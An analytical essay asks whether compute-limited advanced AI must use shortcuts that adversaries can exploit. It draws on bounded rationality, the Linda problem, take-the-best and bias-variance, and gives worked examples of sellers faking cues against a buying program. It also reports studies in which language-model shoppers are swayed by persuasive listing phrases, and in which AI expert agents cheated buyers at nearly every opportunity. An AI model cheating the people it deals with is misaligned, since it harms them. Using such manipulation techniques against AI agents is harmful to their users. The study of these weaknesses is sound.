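# Must advanced AI with limited computing power rely on shortcuts that adversaries can exploit?

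## The argument and the terms it depends on

An agent with limited time, memory or computing power cannot work out the best option for every decision it faces. It can save effort with a shortcut, a rule that skips some of the information or calculation, but such a rule works well in some situations and badly in others. An adversary can exploit the shortcut if it can bring about the bad situations and gain from them. Psychologists, economists and computer scientists have studied versions of this problem, mostly in people and game-playing programs, and their results bear on whether advanced AI must have similar weaknesses.

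The general subject is bounded rationality. Economic theory in the 1950s described a chooser who knew every option, foresaw every consequence and could solve whatever optimization problem followed. Herbert Simon, an American economist and computer scientist, proposed in 1955 to replace this figure with one whose information and computing capacity match those of real organisms in their real surroundings, as the Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy's *Bounded Rationality* recounts. The worry about exploitation adds an opponent to Simon's picture. Written out, it has five premises and a conclusion:

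1. A shortcut works only in environments that suit it.
2. Limited computation makes shortcuts unavoidable.
3. Where a shortcut fails, an opponent can profit.
4. Opponents can find such failures at a cost they can bear.
5. The agent cannot find and repair the failures first.

Therefore advanced AI will be exploitable.

Each premise can fail while the others hold, and a good deal turns on what the words mean.

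### Terms

A *resource-bounded agent* is one with limited time, memory or computing power for its decisions. The Internet Encyclopedia of Philosophy's *Resource Bounded Agents* is mainly about people, but its grounds cover anything with a body: sensors have finite resolution, processing has a top speed, and memory is imperfect. The philosopher Christopher Cherniak showed how soon such limits matter. Someone with as few as 140 beliefs who wants to check them all for consistency by brute force has 2^140 combinations of true and false to go through, about 1.4 × 10^42, and an ultra-fast supercomputer would need 20 billion years for the job. (The encyclopedia entry describes these as pairs of beliefs, but 140 beliefs form only 9,730 pairs.)

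Better hardware raises the limit on computing power but does not remove it. Under Landauer's principle, a 1961 result in physics, erasing a bit of information always releases at least a minimum amount of heat, and the Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy entry concludes that every reasoner has bounds. But an agent with limited computing power may still have enough for its task. Showing that it must rely on shortcuts requires a further argument that some tasks are intractable, meaning that the computation they need grows beyond what any feasible machine can do.

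A *heuristic*, or shortcut, is a decision rule that ignores some of the available information or skips some of the computation, and does not guarantee the best answer. Gigerenzer and Gaissmaier (2011), in *Heuristic decision making*, define heuristics as efficient processes that ignore part of the information, and treat their accuracy as something to measure rather than assume. Skipping computation is often sensible. The statistician Leonard Savage pointed out that the strict theory of rational choice would require a person who had to bet on a remote digit of π to compute that digit, even if the computing cost more than the prize.

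An agent's *environment* consists of the situations it meets, how often each occurs, and the other agents acting in them. The definition includes other agents because they respond to what the agent does. An *adversary* is an agent that gains from another agent's errors and acts to bring them about. To *exploit* an error is to gain from it repeatedly, with gains that exceed the resources spent finding and using it.

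### A buyer that trusts high prices

Suppose a company uses a program to buy its office equipment. To save computation, the program picks the most expensive offer within budget, on the assumption that better products cost more, instead of reading the specifications, collecting test results and comparing warranties for each purchase. As long as prices roughly follow what the goods cost to make, this rule picks decent equipment and saves nearly all of the computation. Then one seller notices that its orders rise whenever its price does. It raises the price without changing the product, its rivals do the same, and soon price has nothing to do with quality. The program still follows the same rule, but its environment has become hostile, in the sense that others now manipulate the cue it relies on for their own gain.

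The story contains all five premises. The rule depends on honest prices (1), the program cannot study every offer in full (2), the seller keeps the difference (3), the seller learns the rule from a few trial prices (4), and the company does not notice in time (5).

People also follow this rule when they judge quality by price. Rao (2005), in *The Quality of Price as a Quality Cue*, recounts the case of a hosiery retailer whose sales jumped after it raised a price from $1.00 to $1.14. The usual explanation is that comparing products directly is daunting, and going by price had worked reasonably well before. But price is a weak guide to quality. Rao cites a correlation of .27 between price and objective quality, which means that price accounts for about 7 percent of the variation in quality. For some goods, such as hot-air corn poppers, the more expensive product has turned out to be worse.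 Chicago Booth's *Is the Food Really Better at Expensive Restaurants* reports that price is a better guide to quality for wine than for laundry detergent. Rice Business' *When High Prices Attract and Low Prices Repel* warns that savvy marketers tend to set high prices where buyers find quality hard to assess. Those are also the cases where the rule saves buyers the most work.

However, self-interested sellers do not always make price an unreliable cue to quality. Rao also describes economists' account of high prices as honest signals. A very high price at first drives away everyone except buyers who already know the product is good. The seller recovers the lost sales only later, when word of the quality spreads. A seller of poor goods would never recover them, and so has no reason to copy the price. Buyers can then safely use price as a shortcut, because self-interested sellers won't fake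 the cue when doing so costs more than it earns.

The example is too simple to describe actual shopping software. Buecheler, Berbeglia and Guo (2026), in *A Cue's Hidden Price*, offered language models two identical products, one priced 10 percent higher. GPT-4o, Claude Sonnet and Llama-3.3-70B almost never chose the more expensive one, though the small model Nova Micro did so 44 percent of the time. Other cues did sway the models. When a sentence in the listing called a pair of headphones the number one best seller, with over 100,000 customers, the price had to rise by about 21 percent before GPT-4o chose them only half the time.

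### Three meanings of "exploitable"

The conclusion that advanced AI will be exploitable can mean at least three things:

- Some input causes the agent to make an error.
- Some adversary can find such an input at a cost it can afford.
- An adversary can profit from the error again and again.

Invented numbers for the office-equipment buyer show the difference. Suppose a seller spends $2,000 on trial prices before it works out the rule, and the higher price then brings in an extra $10 per sale. The error exists whether or not anyone looks for it, and any seller with $2,000 to spare can find it. But the seller breaks even only at the 200th sale. If the company notices its rising bills and changes the rule after 150 sales, the seller has lost $500.

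Premises 1 and 2 support only the claim that bad inputs exist. The claim that an adversary can find them with feasible effort depends on premise 4, and the claim that it can keep profiting from them also requires premises 3 and 5. The argument also assumes, though none of the five premises states it, that the adversary can create the situation in which the shortcut fails. Ning (2026) points out in *Accuracy Is Not Welfare* that a seller may control the wording, order and price of an offer without controlling how much the buyer values the service or uses it. Such a seller cannot exploit a shortcut that fails only when the buyer's usage is unusual.

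Ning's own experiment shows why counting errors is a poor way to measure exploitability. A language model chose between two subscription contracts, or neither. Each seller could add a monthly markup of 0, 4 or 8 units and state its fees in one of three ways, ranging from plain to awkward. The model picked the best offer in 84 percent of decisions with a calculator and in 69 percent when it had verified total prices instead. Ning then worked out which combinations of offers would be stable, meaning that neither seller could gain by changing its own offer, and took the stable outcome worst for the consumer. On this measure, the consumer kept 33 units of surplus with the calculator and 53 with the verified totals, so the buyer that made fewer errors did worse once sellers took its errors into account. This reversal is only suggestive, since recomputing the stable outcomes on resampled scenarios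 gave differences anywhere from −13 to +34 units. Ning also calculated the sellers' best choices for them, so no seller had to discover anything. Ning states that a profitable error does not show that a seller will find or exploit it, which would take evidence about what sellers know and how they learn.

Competition among adversaries can also erase their gains. In *LLM-Agent Interactions on Markets with Information Asymmetries* (2026), AI buyers dealt with AI experts who knew better than they did what service they needed, as a garage does with a car owner. Experts told to serve themselves, or given no stated objective, often cheated at close to every opportunity. But they undercut one another so much that prices mostly fell to between 2.7 and 4.7, compared with 5.2 to 5.8 in an earlier experiment with people, and buyers got more of the surplus than the experts in all but two conditions. Premise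 3 therefore needs some care, because an opponent may profit from a particular failure while the agent still does well in the market as a whole.

### "Necessarily" and "usually"

"Will be exploitable" might mean that every agent with limited computation must be exploitable, however well it is designed, or that most agents people actually build will be. A single counterexample refutes the first claim, but the second can still be true if counterexamples are rare.

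Counterexamples are easy to find for narrow tasks. A buyer choosing between two identical products can follow the rule "take the cheaper", which needs almost no computation and gives the right answer at every pair of prices. No seller can gain by raising its price against this buyer, so limited computation does not force an exploitable shortcut here. A defender of the necessary version has to show that every capable agent also faces harder tasks, and that opponents can use those tasks to attack it. The two versions also need different evidence. A successful attack on one AI system adds to the evidence that such weaknesses are common but does little to show that they are unavoidable. A theorem might prove that every bounded agent errs somewhere, but it would matter little in practice if the errors were too rare or took too many resources to find.

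### Too little computation or too little data

Many errors come from limited data rather than limited computation, the cause given in the argument. A faster processor would help a buyer who has a thousand test reports and no time to read them, but not a buyer whose only data on a new product is three reviews.

Statisticians have a standard way to describe the second predicament. They split the average squared error of a prediction into parts:

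expected squared error = bias² + variance + noise

Bias is the error that remains after averaging a method's predictions over many possible samples of data. Variance is how much the predictions change from one sample to the next, and noise is whatever no method could predict. A flexible method that uses all the available information tends to have low bias and high variance, so when data are scarce, a crude rule can have a smaller total error, even with unlimited computing power. Gigerenzer and Brighton (2009) conclude in *Homo Heuristicus* that a biased mind that ignores information can handle uncertainty better than an unbiased one that relies on more resource-intensive processing. This challenges the argument as it stands, because it makes shortcuts partly a response to uncertainty and not just to a shortage of computing power. It also suggests another reason for the same conclusion, since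 an agent with unlimited computing power might still do best with a shortcut, and an adversary might find where that shortcut fails.

Some errors seem to come from neither shortage. In *A Framework for Studying AI Agent Behavior* (2025), Cherep, Ma and colleagues ran 17 language models through more than 80,000 trials in a simulated online shop, varying ratings, prices, product order and persuasive phrases. Changing one of these could shift a model's choices by as much as 90 percentage points, while the average effects on people were 10 points or less. Cherep and colleagues stress that the models showed these strong biases without the cognitive constraints that underlie human biases. Comparing two product pages takes a large model little computation, so habits learned in training seem a more likely cause than limited computing power. Not every shift was a mistake, though, because the shopper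 in the main trials had stated no preferences, and a model that relies heavily on customer ratings may be doing roughly what its user would want.

### Two research traditions

Most of what researchers know about people's mental shortcuts, or heuristics, comes from two rival traditions. The heuristics-and-biases tradition began in the 1970s, when Amos Tversky and Daniel Kahneman ran experiments comparing people's judgments with the rules of probability and logic. Researchers in this tradition have since documented many systematic errors, which they trace to the heuristics people use. In the ecological rationality program, Gerd Gigerenzer, Peter Todd and others argue that whether a heuristic is good or bad depends on the environment. They write heuristics out as step-by-step procedures and test where each one beats more elaborate methods.

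According to the Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy, both schools agree that heuristics are biased but disagree sharply over whether the bias is a sign of irrationality. Neither has much reason to dispute premise 1. They dispute how to judge a shortcut that errs in a psychologist's laboratory but works well outside it.

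## The case that heuristics produce systematic errors

In *Judgment under Uncertainty* (1974), the article that launched their program, Tversky and Kahneman called heuristics highly economical and usually effective, but warned that they produce systematic and sometimes severe errors. The article begins with how people judge distance. An object with sharp outlines looks near and a blurred one looks far. This usually works, since distant objects do look less sharp than near ones in the same scene. But in haze everything looks blurred, so people overestimate distances, and on a very clear day they underestimate them. Someone who knows the weather can therefore predict the direction of the error.

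The article describes three heuristics. With *representativeness*, people judge how likely someone is to belong to a group by how closely the person resembles a typical member. With *availability*, they judge how common something is by how easily examples come to mind. With *anchoring*, they start from a number already at hand and adjust it, usually too little.

### Answering an easier question

In his 2002 Nobel lecture, Kahneman drew on a more general account of such heuristics that he had developed with the psychologist Shane Frederick. In what they called *attribute substitution*, people faced with a hard question answer an easier one instead, often without noticing. This saves work. To estimate the probability that a particular woman is a bank teller, people would need to know how many women are bank tellers and how people like her choose careers, but they immediately have an impression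 of how much she resembles one.

The best-known demonstration is the Linda problem, from Tversky and Kahneman's *Extensional Versus Intuitive Reasoning* (1983). Linda is a fictitious woman of 31, single, outspoken and very bright. As a student, she majored in philosophy, cared deeply about discrimination and social justice, and joined anti-nuclear demonstrations. Respondents ranked eight statements about her by probability, including "Linda is a bank teller" and "Linda is a bank teller and is active in the feminist movement."

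The longer statement cannot be the more probable of the two, because every feminist bank teller is a bank teller. For any claims A and B,

P(A) = P(A and B) + P(A and not B) ≥ P(A and B)

This is the *conjunction rule*, and Tversky and Kahneman call violating it in a direct comparison the *conjunction fallacy*. Of 88 undergraduates with no background in statistics, 89 percent ranked the feminist bank teller above the bank teller. So did 85 percent of 32 doctoral students in decision science, who had taken several advanced courses in probability and related subjects. Another group ranked the same statements by how much Linda resembled the typical member of each class, and the average rankings for probability and resemblance correlated at .98. Respondents apparently judged resemblance instead of probability. When Tversky and Kahneman left out the description and called Linda only a 31-year-old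 woman, almost everyone obeyed the rule.

They then tried to make the relation between the two statements more obvious. The table gives the share of respondents who still judged "feminist bank teller" more likely than "bank teller".

| Task | Respondents | Share |
|---|---|---|
| Choose the more probable of the two statements | 142 undergraduates | 85% |
| Rate each statement on a nine-point scale | 119 undergraduates | 82% |
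| The same, with "bank teller whether or not she is active in the feminist movement" | 75 undergraduates | 57% |
| Choose which statement to bet on, to win $10 | 60 undergraduates | 56% |
| Rate each statement on a nine-point scale | 64 graduate students with several statistics courses | 36% |

Expertise in the subject did not prevent the error either. Tversky and Kahneman gave 103 internists short case histories and asked them to rank possible symptoms by probability. For a woman with a blood clot in the lung, the list might include partial paralysis, which is very unusual in such cases, and the combination of partial paralysis with shortness of breath, which is typical. In direct comparisons, an average of 91 percent of the rankings put the combination above the unusual symptom alone. Of the 62 doctors who answered a question about how they read the symptom, 60 said they had not taken "partial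 paralysis" to mean partial paralysis and nothing else, a reading that could have justified their ranking.

Students made the same error in a dice game that didn't use the word "probable". The die had four green faces and two red ones, and students won $25 if the sequence they picked appeared anywhere in 20 rolls. About 65 percent of those playing for real money picked green-red-green-red-red-red over red-green-red-red-red. The longer sequence has more green, so it looks more like the die. But it contains the shorter one, so it can never win when the shorter one loses. The chance of winning is about 8.1 percent for the longer sequence and 12.5 percent for the shorter, so the choice cost a student about $1.10 in expected winnings.

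Tversky and Kahneman designed these problems to bring out the error, and they note that the results do not measure how common it is in ordinary life. But the experiments show that someone who designs the questions can lead most people to make the error.

### Benign and hostile environments

If people judge probability by resemblance, whoever writes the description can influence the judgment. Tversky and Kahneman give the example of a lawyer who fills gaps in a case with guesses about motive or method. Each guess can only lower the probability that the whole account is true, yet it may make the account more convincing. They found a similar effect among 115 participants, most of them professional analysts, at a forecasting congress in 1982. One group put the probability that the United States and the Soviet Union would suspend diplomatic relations the next year at 0.14 percent on average. A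 second group put the probability of both a Russian invasion of Poland and such a suspension at 0.47 percent.

*Dual-Process Theories of Higher Cognition* (Evans and Stanovich, 2013) describes the environments in which shortcuts of this kind do well or badly. It distinguishes fast, automatic thinking from slower reasoning that relies on working memory, the small store in which people hold what they are thinking about. An environment is *benign* for fast thinking if it contains useful cues that the person has practiced responding to, and nobody who will adjust their behavior to exploit people who rely on fast thinking alone.

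An environment can therefore be *hostile* in two ways. It may lack usable cues, so people rely on an attribute only weakly related to what they want to know. Or other agents may arrange the cues for their own advantage, as the sellers did with the office-equipment buyer and as advertisers and supermarket designers do with people. Evans and Stanovich expect fast thinking to be only modestly associated with bad answers in benign environments and much more strongly in hostile ones, but they give no measurements of this difference.

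A heuristic that fails only when cues are missing may fail about as often next year as it does now. But its past success is a poor guide if others can manipulate the cues. A good record can lead more people to rely on a cue, and once enough people do, the cue becomes worth faking.

### Why predictable errors are worth more

An adversary usually gains more from a systematic error than from a random one of the same size. Suppose a chair costs a seller $80 to supply and is worth $100 to any buyer. A buyer who judges it correctly will pay up to $100, so the seller can make $20. A second buyer overvalues anything with a best-seller badge by $10, so the seller adds a badge, charges $110 and makes $30 every time. A third buyer makes errors of the same size at random, valuing the chair at $90 or $110 with equal probability. If the seller charges this buyer $110, the chair sells only half the time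 and the seller averages $15 per offer. Charging $90 makes $10, so either price earns the seller less than the $20 from the buyer who judges correctly.

Random errors can still be exploited. If the chair cost $95 to supply, the seller would make $5 from the accurate buyer but average $7.50 from the erratic one by charging $110, because the erratic buyer accepts only after overestimating the chair's value. An adversary that can easily make many offers can wait for such mistakes.

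A seller exploiting a systematic error doesn't have to wait for buyers to make a mistake. The seller decides when to show the badge, and can try it on one buyer before using it on others who share the bias. Most respondents made the same mistake about Linda, so a trick that worked on the first would probably have worked on the next. Shared errors also add up across many people instead of cancelling out, as random errors tend to.

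### People who avoid the errors

On each of the classic tasks, some people give the *normative* answer, the one that logic or probability theory prescribes. Stanovich and his collaborator Richard West studied who these people are, and Evans and Stanovich summarize the results. More often than not, people who score higher on intelligence tests are more likely to give the normative answer and less likely to give the most common one. Other experiments suggest that the normative answer takes more effort. People who committed the conjunction fallacy answered faster than those who did not, and correct answers to the Linda problem fell sharply when respondents had to answer while holding other material in memory.

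These findings give some support to the premise that limited computation leads to exploitable shortcuts, since people err more when they have less mental capacity to spare. They also suggest that such errors are not inevitable. Many people solve the Linda problem, so a more capable agent should be able to solve it too, along with other problems that people get wrong only because they strain working memory.

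But ability helps an agent only when the agent uses it. Evans and Stanovich describe experiments on belief bias, the tendency to accept an argument because its conclusion is believable. The more able participants suppressed this bias only when the experimenters specifically told them to reason logically. Ability also made little difference on versions of a task that offered an easy route to the right answer.

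The 1983 study also gives a stronger reason to doubt that capable agents will be safe. Tversky and Kahneman ran an indirect test in which each respondent's list included either the bank teller or the feminist bank teller, but not both. The doctoral students gave the feminist bank teller an average rank of 3.1 and the bank teller 4.3, with 1 as the most probable. The untrained undergraduates gave 3.3 and 4.4. Training in statistics helped people apply the conjunction rule when they could see both statements, but it did not change their impression of Linda.

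An adversary would normally show only the detailed version. To protect itself, an agent would have to check, for every claim, whether a broader claim seems less probable to it, and Tversky and Kahneman think this is often not feasible. The number of combinations to check quickly becomes unmanageable, as it did for Cherniak's believer with 140 beliefs. More capability should therefore help most with errors that an agent has some reason to look for. It is uncertain how far differences among people carry over to machines, since a machine's errors may have other causes.

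### Gigerenzer's objections and the 1996 exchange

Gigerenzer denies that most of these answers are errors. His main argument in *How to Make Cognitive Illusions Disappear* (1991) is about the meaning of probability. Frequentists define probability as how often something happens in the long run, so to them a statement about one woman's job has no probability, and no answer about Linda can violate probability theory. In *On Narrow Norms and Vague Heuristics* (1996), he adds that "probable" can mean "plausible" in ordinary English, and that 20 to 50 percent of participants seem to take "Linda is a bank teller" to imply that she is not a feminist. Participants who read it that way can rank the feminist bank teller higher without violating probability theory.

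Kahneman and Tversky (1996), in *On the Reality of Cognitive Illusions*, answer that people make and understand statements about single events all the time. Anyone would agree that a person is less likely to die within a week than within a year, and would call the opposite claim a mistake. The bets are harder for Gigerenzer to explain away, because a student who picks the longer dice sequence lowers their chance of winning, whatever "probable" means. The philosopher Peter Vranas takes a middle position in *Gigerenzer's normative critique of Kahneman and Tversky* (2000). He reads Gigerenzer as complaining that researchers assumed their norms without argument, and then supplies arguments for the conjunction rule, including that people who violate the rules of probability can be led into bets they are sure to lose.

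Gigerenzer's second objection is that the heuristics are too vague to explain anything. If people ignore how common a condition is, a researcher can blame representativeness, and if they give it too much weight, the researcher can blame anchoring. Kahneman and Tversky reply that representativeness needs no prior definition because experimenters can measure it, by asking one group to rank outcomes by resemblance and another to rank them by probability. That works for a given problem, but researchers still cannot predict which heuristic people will use on a new one. This gap matters less to an adversary, who can find exploitable errors by trial, without a theory of them.

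The third dispute is over how questions are worded. According to Gigerenzer, the rate of conjunction errors drops from about 85 percent to 20 percent or less when researchers ask how many of 100 women like Linda are bank tellers and how many are feminist bank tellers. Kahneman and Tversky had found this effect themselves in their 1983 study. When asked for percentages, 65 percent of respondents gave a higher figure for men who had had a heart attack and were over 55 than for men who had had a heart attack. That share fell to 25 percent when respondents gave numbers out of 100 men, and to 11 percent when they also estimated how many of the men were over 55.

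Kahneman and Tversky think counting helps because it shows people that one group is part of the other, but only when they see both questions. To test this, they asked Stanford students to estimate how many of 1,000 women who fit Linda's description were bank tellers, how many were feminist bank tellers, or both numbers. Of the students who estimated both, 64 percent obeyed the conjunction rule. Among those who estimated only one, the median answer was "more than 50" for feminist bank tellers and "13–20" for bank tellers. Gigerenzer objects that none of these students contradicted themselves, since each gave only one answer. Kahneman and Tversky compare this objection to rejecting a drug trial because no patient took both the drug and the alternative. The comparison between groups is more relevant to exploitation, because an adversary who wants a high estimate can ask only the question that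 produces it.

Gigerenzer's work on overconfidence shows that the way a question is asked can also protect people. In one experiment in his 1991 chapter, 80 participants answered general-knowledge questions with an average confidence of 67 percent but got only 52 percent right. When asked after each set of 50 how many they had got right, they estimated 52 percent. If such a person paid 67 cents for each ticket worth $1 if an answer was correct, the seller would gain about 15 cents per ticket. Yet the same person knew enough to refuse a bundle of the tickets at that price. Kahneman and Tversky point out that overconfidence in single answers persists in other studies with somewhat harder questions, and that decisions such as whether to have an operation come one at a time.

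Some older findings have held up less well. In *The rationality wars*, Gigerenzer (2024) reports that the only attempt to replicate a 1973 study of availability, in which people judged how often letters occur in different positions in words, found no systematic bias. But he accepts the basic Linda result of about 85 percent and disputes only what it means.

### When to trust intuition

Kahneman later worked with Gary Klein, a psychologist who had studied the successful intuitions of firefighters and other experts, to find out where their views differed. In *Conditions for Intuitive Expertise* (2009), they agreed on two conditions for trusting an expert's intuition. The environment must contain stable relations between observable cues and later outcomes, and the expert must have had a chance to learn those relations through long practice with quick, clear feedback. Firefighters and nurses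 often work under such conditions, while stock pickers and long-range political forecasters do not. People can feel sure of an intuition they had no way to learn, so confidence alone is not a reason to trust it.

An adversary can attack both conditions. A seller can break the link between price and quality after a buyer has learned to trust it, or sell goods whose defects appear only years later, when the feedback comes too late to help. But people can still develop skilled intuition when they face opponents. Kahneman and Klein count poker among the uncertain environments that still offer valid cues, and good players learn to use those cues against opponents who are trying to mislead them.

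## The case that heuristics succeed when they fit their environment

Kahneman and Klein's two conditions for trusting an expert's intuition both concern the fit between the expert and the environment. Researchers in the ecological rationality program look for the same kind of fit between simple rules and the environments where people use them.

The program takes its guiding image from Simon, who likened human rationality to a pair of scissors whose blades are the mind's computing capacity and the structure of the environment. Todd, Fiddick and Krauss (2000), in *Ecological rationality and its contents*, take this to mean that mind and environment have to match, and that studying either alone hides how they work together. A rule that seems crude may do well because it relies on the structure of its environment.

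To calculate where a fly ball will land, for example, a fielder would need its distance, speed, angle and spin, as well as the wind and air resistance. Gigerenzer and Brighton describe the *gaze heuristic*, which needs none of these. Once the ball is high in the air, the fielder keeps looking at it and adjusts running speed so that the angle of gaze stays constant. The fielder then reaches the landing spot without having to predict it. According to the Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy, the pilots who landed a crippled airliner on the Hudson River deliberately used a rule of this kind to judge that they could not reach a runway.

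### Take-the-best

The program's most studied rule is *take-the-best*, which Gigerenzer and Goldstein introduced in 1996. It applies when someone has to judge which of two options scores higher on something they can't observe directly, such as which of two cities has more people. The evidence consists of yes-or-no cues, such as whether a city has a soccer team in the top league. The rule has three steps:

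1. Look at the cues one at a time, starting with the most valid.
2. Stop at the first cue that one option has and the other lacks.
3. Choose the option that has it.

If no cue separates the options, the person guesses. A cue's *validity* is the share of pairs in which it points to the correct option, counting only the pairs it separates. Suppose that in each of 50 pairs of cities, only one city has a top-league team, and that city is larger in 40 of the pairs. The cue's validity is then 40/50, or 0.8.

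Take-the-best ignores every cue after the first one that distinguishes the options, but sometimes the later cues could not have changed the answer. Suppose the best possible formula gives four cues the weights 8, 4, 2 and 1, and scores each option by adding up the weights of the cues it has. Option A has only the first cue, and option B has the other three. The formula gives A 8 points and B 4 + 2 + 1 = 7, so it picks A. Take-the-best also picks A, after looking at one cue.

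Four yes-or-no cues allow 16 profiles and 120 pairs of different profiles, and the two methods agree on every pair. If both options have the first cue, or both lack it, the second cue decides, because 4 is more than 2 + 1. If they also tie on the second, the third decides, because 2 is more than 1. The methods agree whenever each weight is larger than the sum of all the weights after it. Such weights are called *noncompensatory*, because the later cues can never make up for an earlier one. With weights of 4, 3, 2 and 1, the formula would give A 4 points and B 6, and take-the-best would choose the wrong option.

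In the first case, take-the-best saves work without losing accuracy. When data are scarce, a simple rule can even gain some.

### How a simpler rule can predict better

The 8-4-2-1 example assumes that someone already knows the right weights. In practice people have to estimate weights from a limited sample, and the estimates contain errors. The earlier division of prediction error into squared bias, variance and noise, written out exactly, shows when those errors cost more than they are worth. Let r(x) be the true average outcome for cases with cues x, and let h(x) be the prediction of a rule after someone has fitted it to a random sample. For a new outcome y, which equals r(x) plus noise with variance σ²,

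E[(y − h(x))²] = (E[h(x)] − r(x))² + Var[h(x)] + σ²

where E stands for an average over many possible samples and outcomes. To derive this, split the error into the noise, the gap between this sample's prediction and the rule's average prediction, and the gap between the average prediction and the truth. After squaring and averaging, the products of different parts cancel and only the three squares remain.

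The Stanford Encyclopedia describes an extreme case, a rule that always predicts 7. Its variance is zero, but its bias is large unless the truth is near 7. Multiple regression is the standard statistical method for finding the weights that best fit a sample. If the true relation is a weighted sum of the cues, regression has no bias. Its variance, averaged over the cases in the sample, is kσ²/n, where k is the number of weights, σ² the noise variance, and n the number of cases. Equal weighting gives every cue the same weight, so it has only one number to estimate. Suppose k is 8, σ² is 100, and equal weighting has a squared bias of 15.

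| Cases in the sample | Regression: bias² + variance + noise | Equal weights: bias² + variance + noise |
|---|---|---|
| 20 | 0 + 40 + 100 = 140 | 15 + 5 + 100 = 120 |
| 200 | 0 + 4 + 100 = 104 | 15 + 0.5 + 100 = 115.5 |

With 20 cases the cruder rule predicts better, even though its weights are wrong. Regression overtakes it at about 47 cases.

Goldstein and Gigerenzer (2009), in *Fast and frugal forecasting*, show the same effect with the weather. They fitted curves of increasing complexity to New York's daily temperatures in 2004. A fairly simple fourth-degree polynomial missed the temperatures by 5.1°F on average, while a 25th-degree polynomial, which has many more adjustable numbers, missed by 4.3°F. But when they used the curves to predict the temperatures of 2005, the fourth-degree curve did best. The more complex curves had *overfitted*, meaning that they matched chance variations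 in 2004 that did not recur. Curves simpler than the fourth-degree one did worse in both years, so simplicity helps only up to a point.

Businesses face the same trade-off when they decide which customers are no longer active. Brighton and Gigerenzer (2015) discuss a rule that classifies customers as inactive if they have bought nothing for nine months. The rule probably has a high bias, but it requires estimating only one number. Goldstein and Gigerenzer report that a rule of this type did as well as a standard statistical model of customer behavior.

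However, the formula applies to squared errors, while take-the-best makes choices that are either right or wrong. The Stanford Encyclopedia notes that when every mistake counts the same, bias and variance no longer add up in this way. A biased score may then do no harm, as long as the better option still scores higher. The formula therefore explains why a simple rule can win, but it doesn't predict by how much in a choice between two options.

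### The contest over 20 data sets

In 1999 Jean Czerlinski, Gigerenzer and Goldstein compared take-the-best with multiple regression and with *tallying*, which counts the cues in favor of each option and gives them all equal weight. They used 20 data sets from psychology, biology, economics and other fields, half of them taken from a textbook on regression. One task was to judge which of two Chicago high schools had the higher dropout rate. Another, which Collins mentions in *Model complexity*, was to predict the fertility of fish. They fitted each method to half of each data set and tested it on the other half.

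| Method | Cues looked up, on average | Correct on the data used for fitting | Correct on new data |
|---|---|---|---|
| Take-the-best | 2.4 | 75% | 71% |
| Tallying | 7.7 | 73% | 69% |
| Multiple regression | 7.7 | 77% | 68% |

Regression was the most accurate method on the data it was fitted to and the least accurate on new data. Its accuracy fell by nine points between the two, while the accuracy of each simple rule fell by four. When Gigerenzer and his colleagues asked audiences to predict the result, experienced decision theorists expected take-the-best to do five to ten points worse than regression.

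But the margins were small, and regression is not the strongest rival. According to the Stanford Encyclopedia, Nick Chater and colleagues found in 2003 that standard machine-learning methods did just as well as take-the-best. The encyclopedia also notes that take-the-best starts with its cues already ranked by validity, so counting the cues it looks up leaves out the work of ranking them.

The averages also hide differences between environments. Goldstein and Gigerenzer report that take-the-best does relatively well when some cues are much more valid than others, when the cues carry overlapping information, and when data are scarce. Tallying does relatively well when the cues are about equally valid and overlap little. The structure of the environment is the second blade of Simon's scissors, so someone who uses a simple rule well has to know, or happen to guess, which kind of environment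 they are in.

Gigerenzer and Brighton take such results as evidence against the belief that more information and computation always help. The results refute that belief for any one method, but an agent with plenty of computing power can try several. It could fit regression, take-the-best and tallying to the same data, test each on cases it had set aside, and use whichever predicts best. It could also build a useful bias into a more elaborate method. The Stanford Encyclopedia notes that Bayesian statisticians do this on purpose by combining the data with prior assumptions. So extra computing power need not make an agent less accurate, although finding a well-matched rule also takes computation.

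Even so, the method that predicts best may be a shortcut that an adversary can exploit. The contest did not test for this, because its data were fixed and no adversary could change them in response to the methods being tested.

### When someone can change the cues

Suppose the office-equipment buyer now uses four cues to choose chairs: a customer rating above 4.5 stars, a five-year warranty, spare parts in stock, and delivery within a week. The weights are again 8, 4, 2 and 1. A good chair has every cue except the high rating, and a bad chair has none of the four. All the rules choose the good chair.

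The seller of the bad chair then buys enough fake reviews to push its rating above 4.5. Take-the-best looks at the ratings, stops, and picks the bad chair. Tallying still picks the good chair, by three cues to one. The seller would have to fake three cues to tie under tallying, and all four to win.

Looking at more cues does not by itself protect the buyer. The full weighted sum uses all four, but the single faked cue still defeats it, by 8 points to 7, because that cue outweighs the other three combined. In this environment the weighted sum and take-the-best always agree, so any change in the cues that fools one also fools the other.

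If the good chair also had a high rating, faking a high rating for the bad chair would only produce a tie on that cue, and the warranty would decide. The seller would also have to lower the good chair's rating, perhaps with fake complaints. Suppose the good chair has the first three cues and the bad chair has none. The seller can then beat take-the-best with two changes, one to each rating, because whoever sets the top cue for both options controls its choice. Beating tallying takes four changes, because the good chair leads by three and each change closes the gap by one.

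But take-the-best can be safer than tallying when the cue it checks first costs much more to fake than the others. Replace the customer rating with a laboratory safety certificate that costs $5,000 to forge, and suppose that faking any other cue costs $50. The good chair has only the certificate, and the bad chair has nothing. The seller can beat tallying for $100 by faking two cheap cues. To beat take-the-best, the seller has to forge the certificate and fake one more cue, for $5,050. If the deception earns an extra $30 per chair, the seller recovers the cost of beating tallying on the fourth sale and the cost of beating take-the-best on the 169th.

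Take-the-best ranks cues only by their validity, which a buyer measures from past cases. A buyer who expects adversaries should also consider how hard each cue is to fake.

A buyer who keeps measuring each cue's validity can recover from an attack. Suppose the top cue was right in 90 of the first 100 comparisons it decided, and the second cue has a validity of 0.7. Fake reviews then make the top cue right only 20 percent of the time. After 40 more comparisons, its overall record is 98 right out of 140, which is also 0.7, and any further decline moves it to second place. The buyer has made 32 bad purchases during those 40 comparisons. The buyer also has to find out that they were bad, which may take years for something like a five-year warranty.

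Even simpler rules can be safe in one setting and exploitable in another. Goldstein and Gigerenzer describe forecasts of Wimbledon men's tennis matches based only on name recognition. In 2003, researchers asked German amateur players which contestants they had heard of and predicted that the better-known player would win each match. These predictions were right 72 percent of the time, compared with 69 percent for the official seedings. In 2005, the best recognition forecast and the seedings were both right 70 percent of the time. Recognition works here because newspapers write more about successful players, and becoming famous does not make anyone play better. But when shoppers choose the brand they recognize, a company can exploit that rule by buying advertising.

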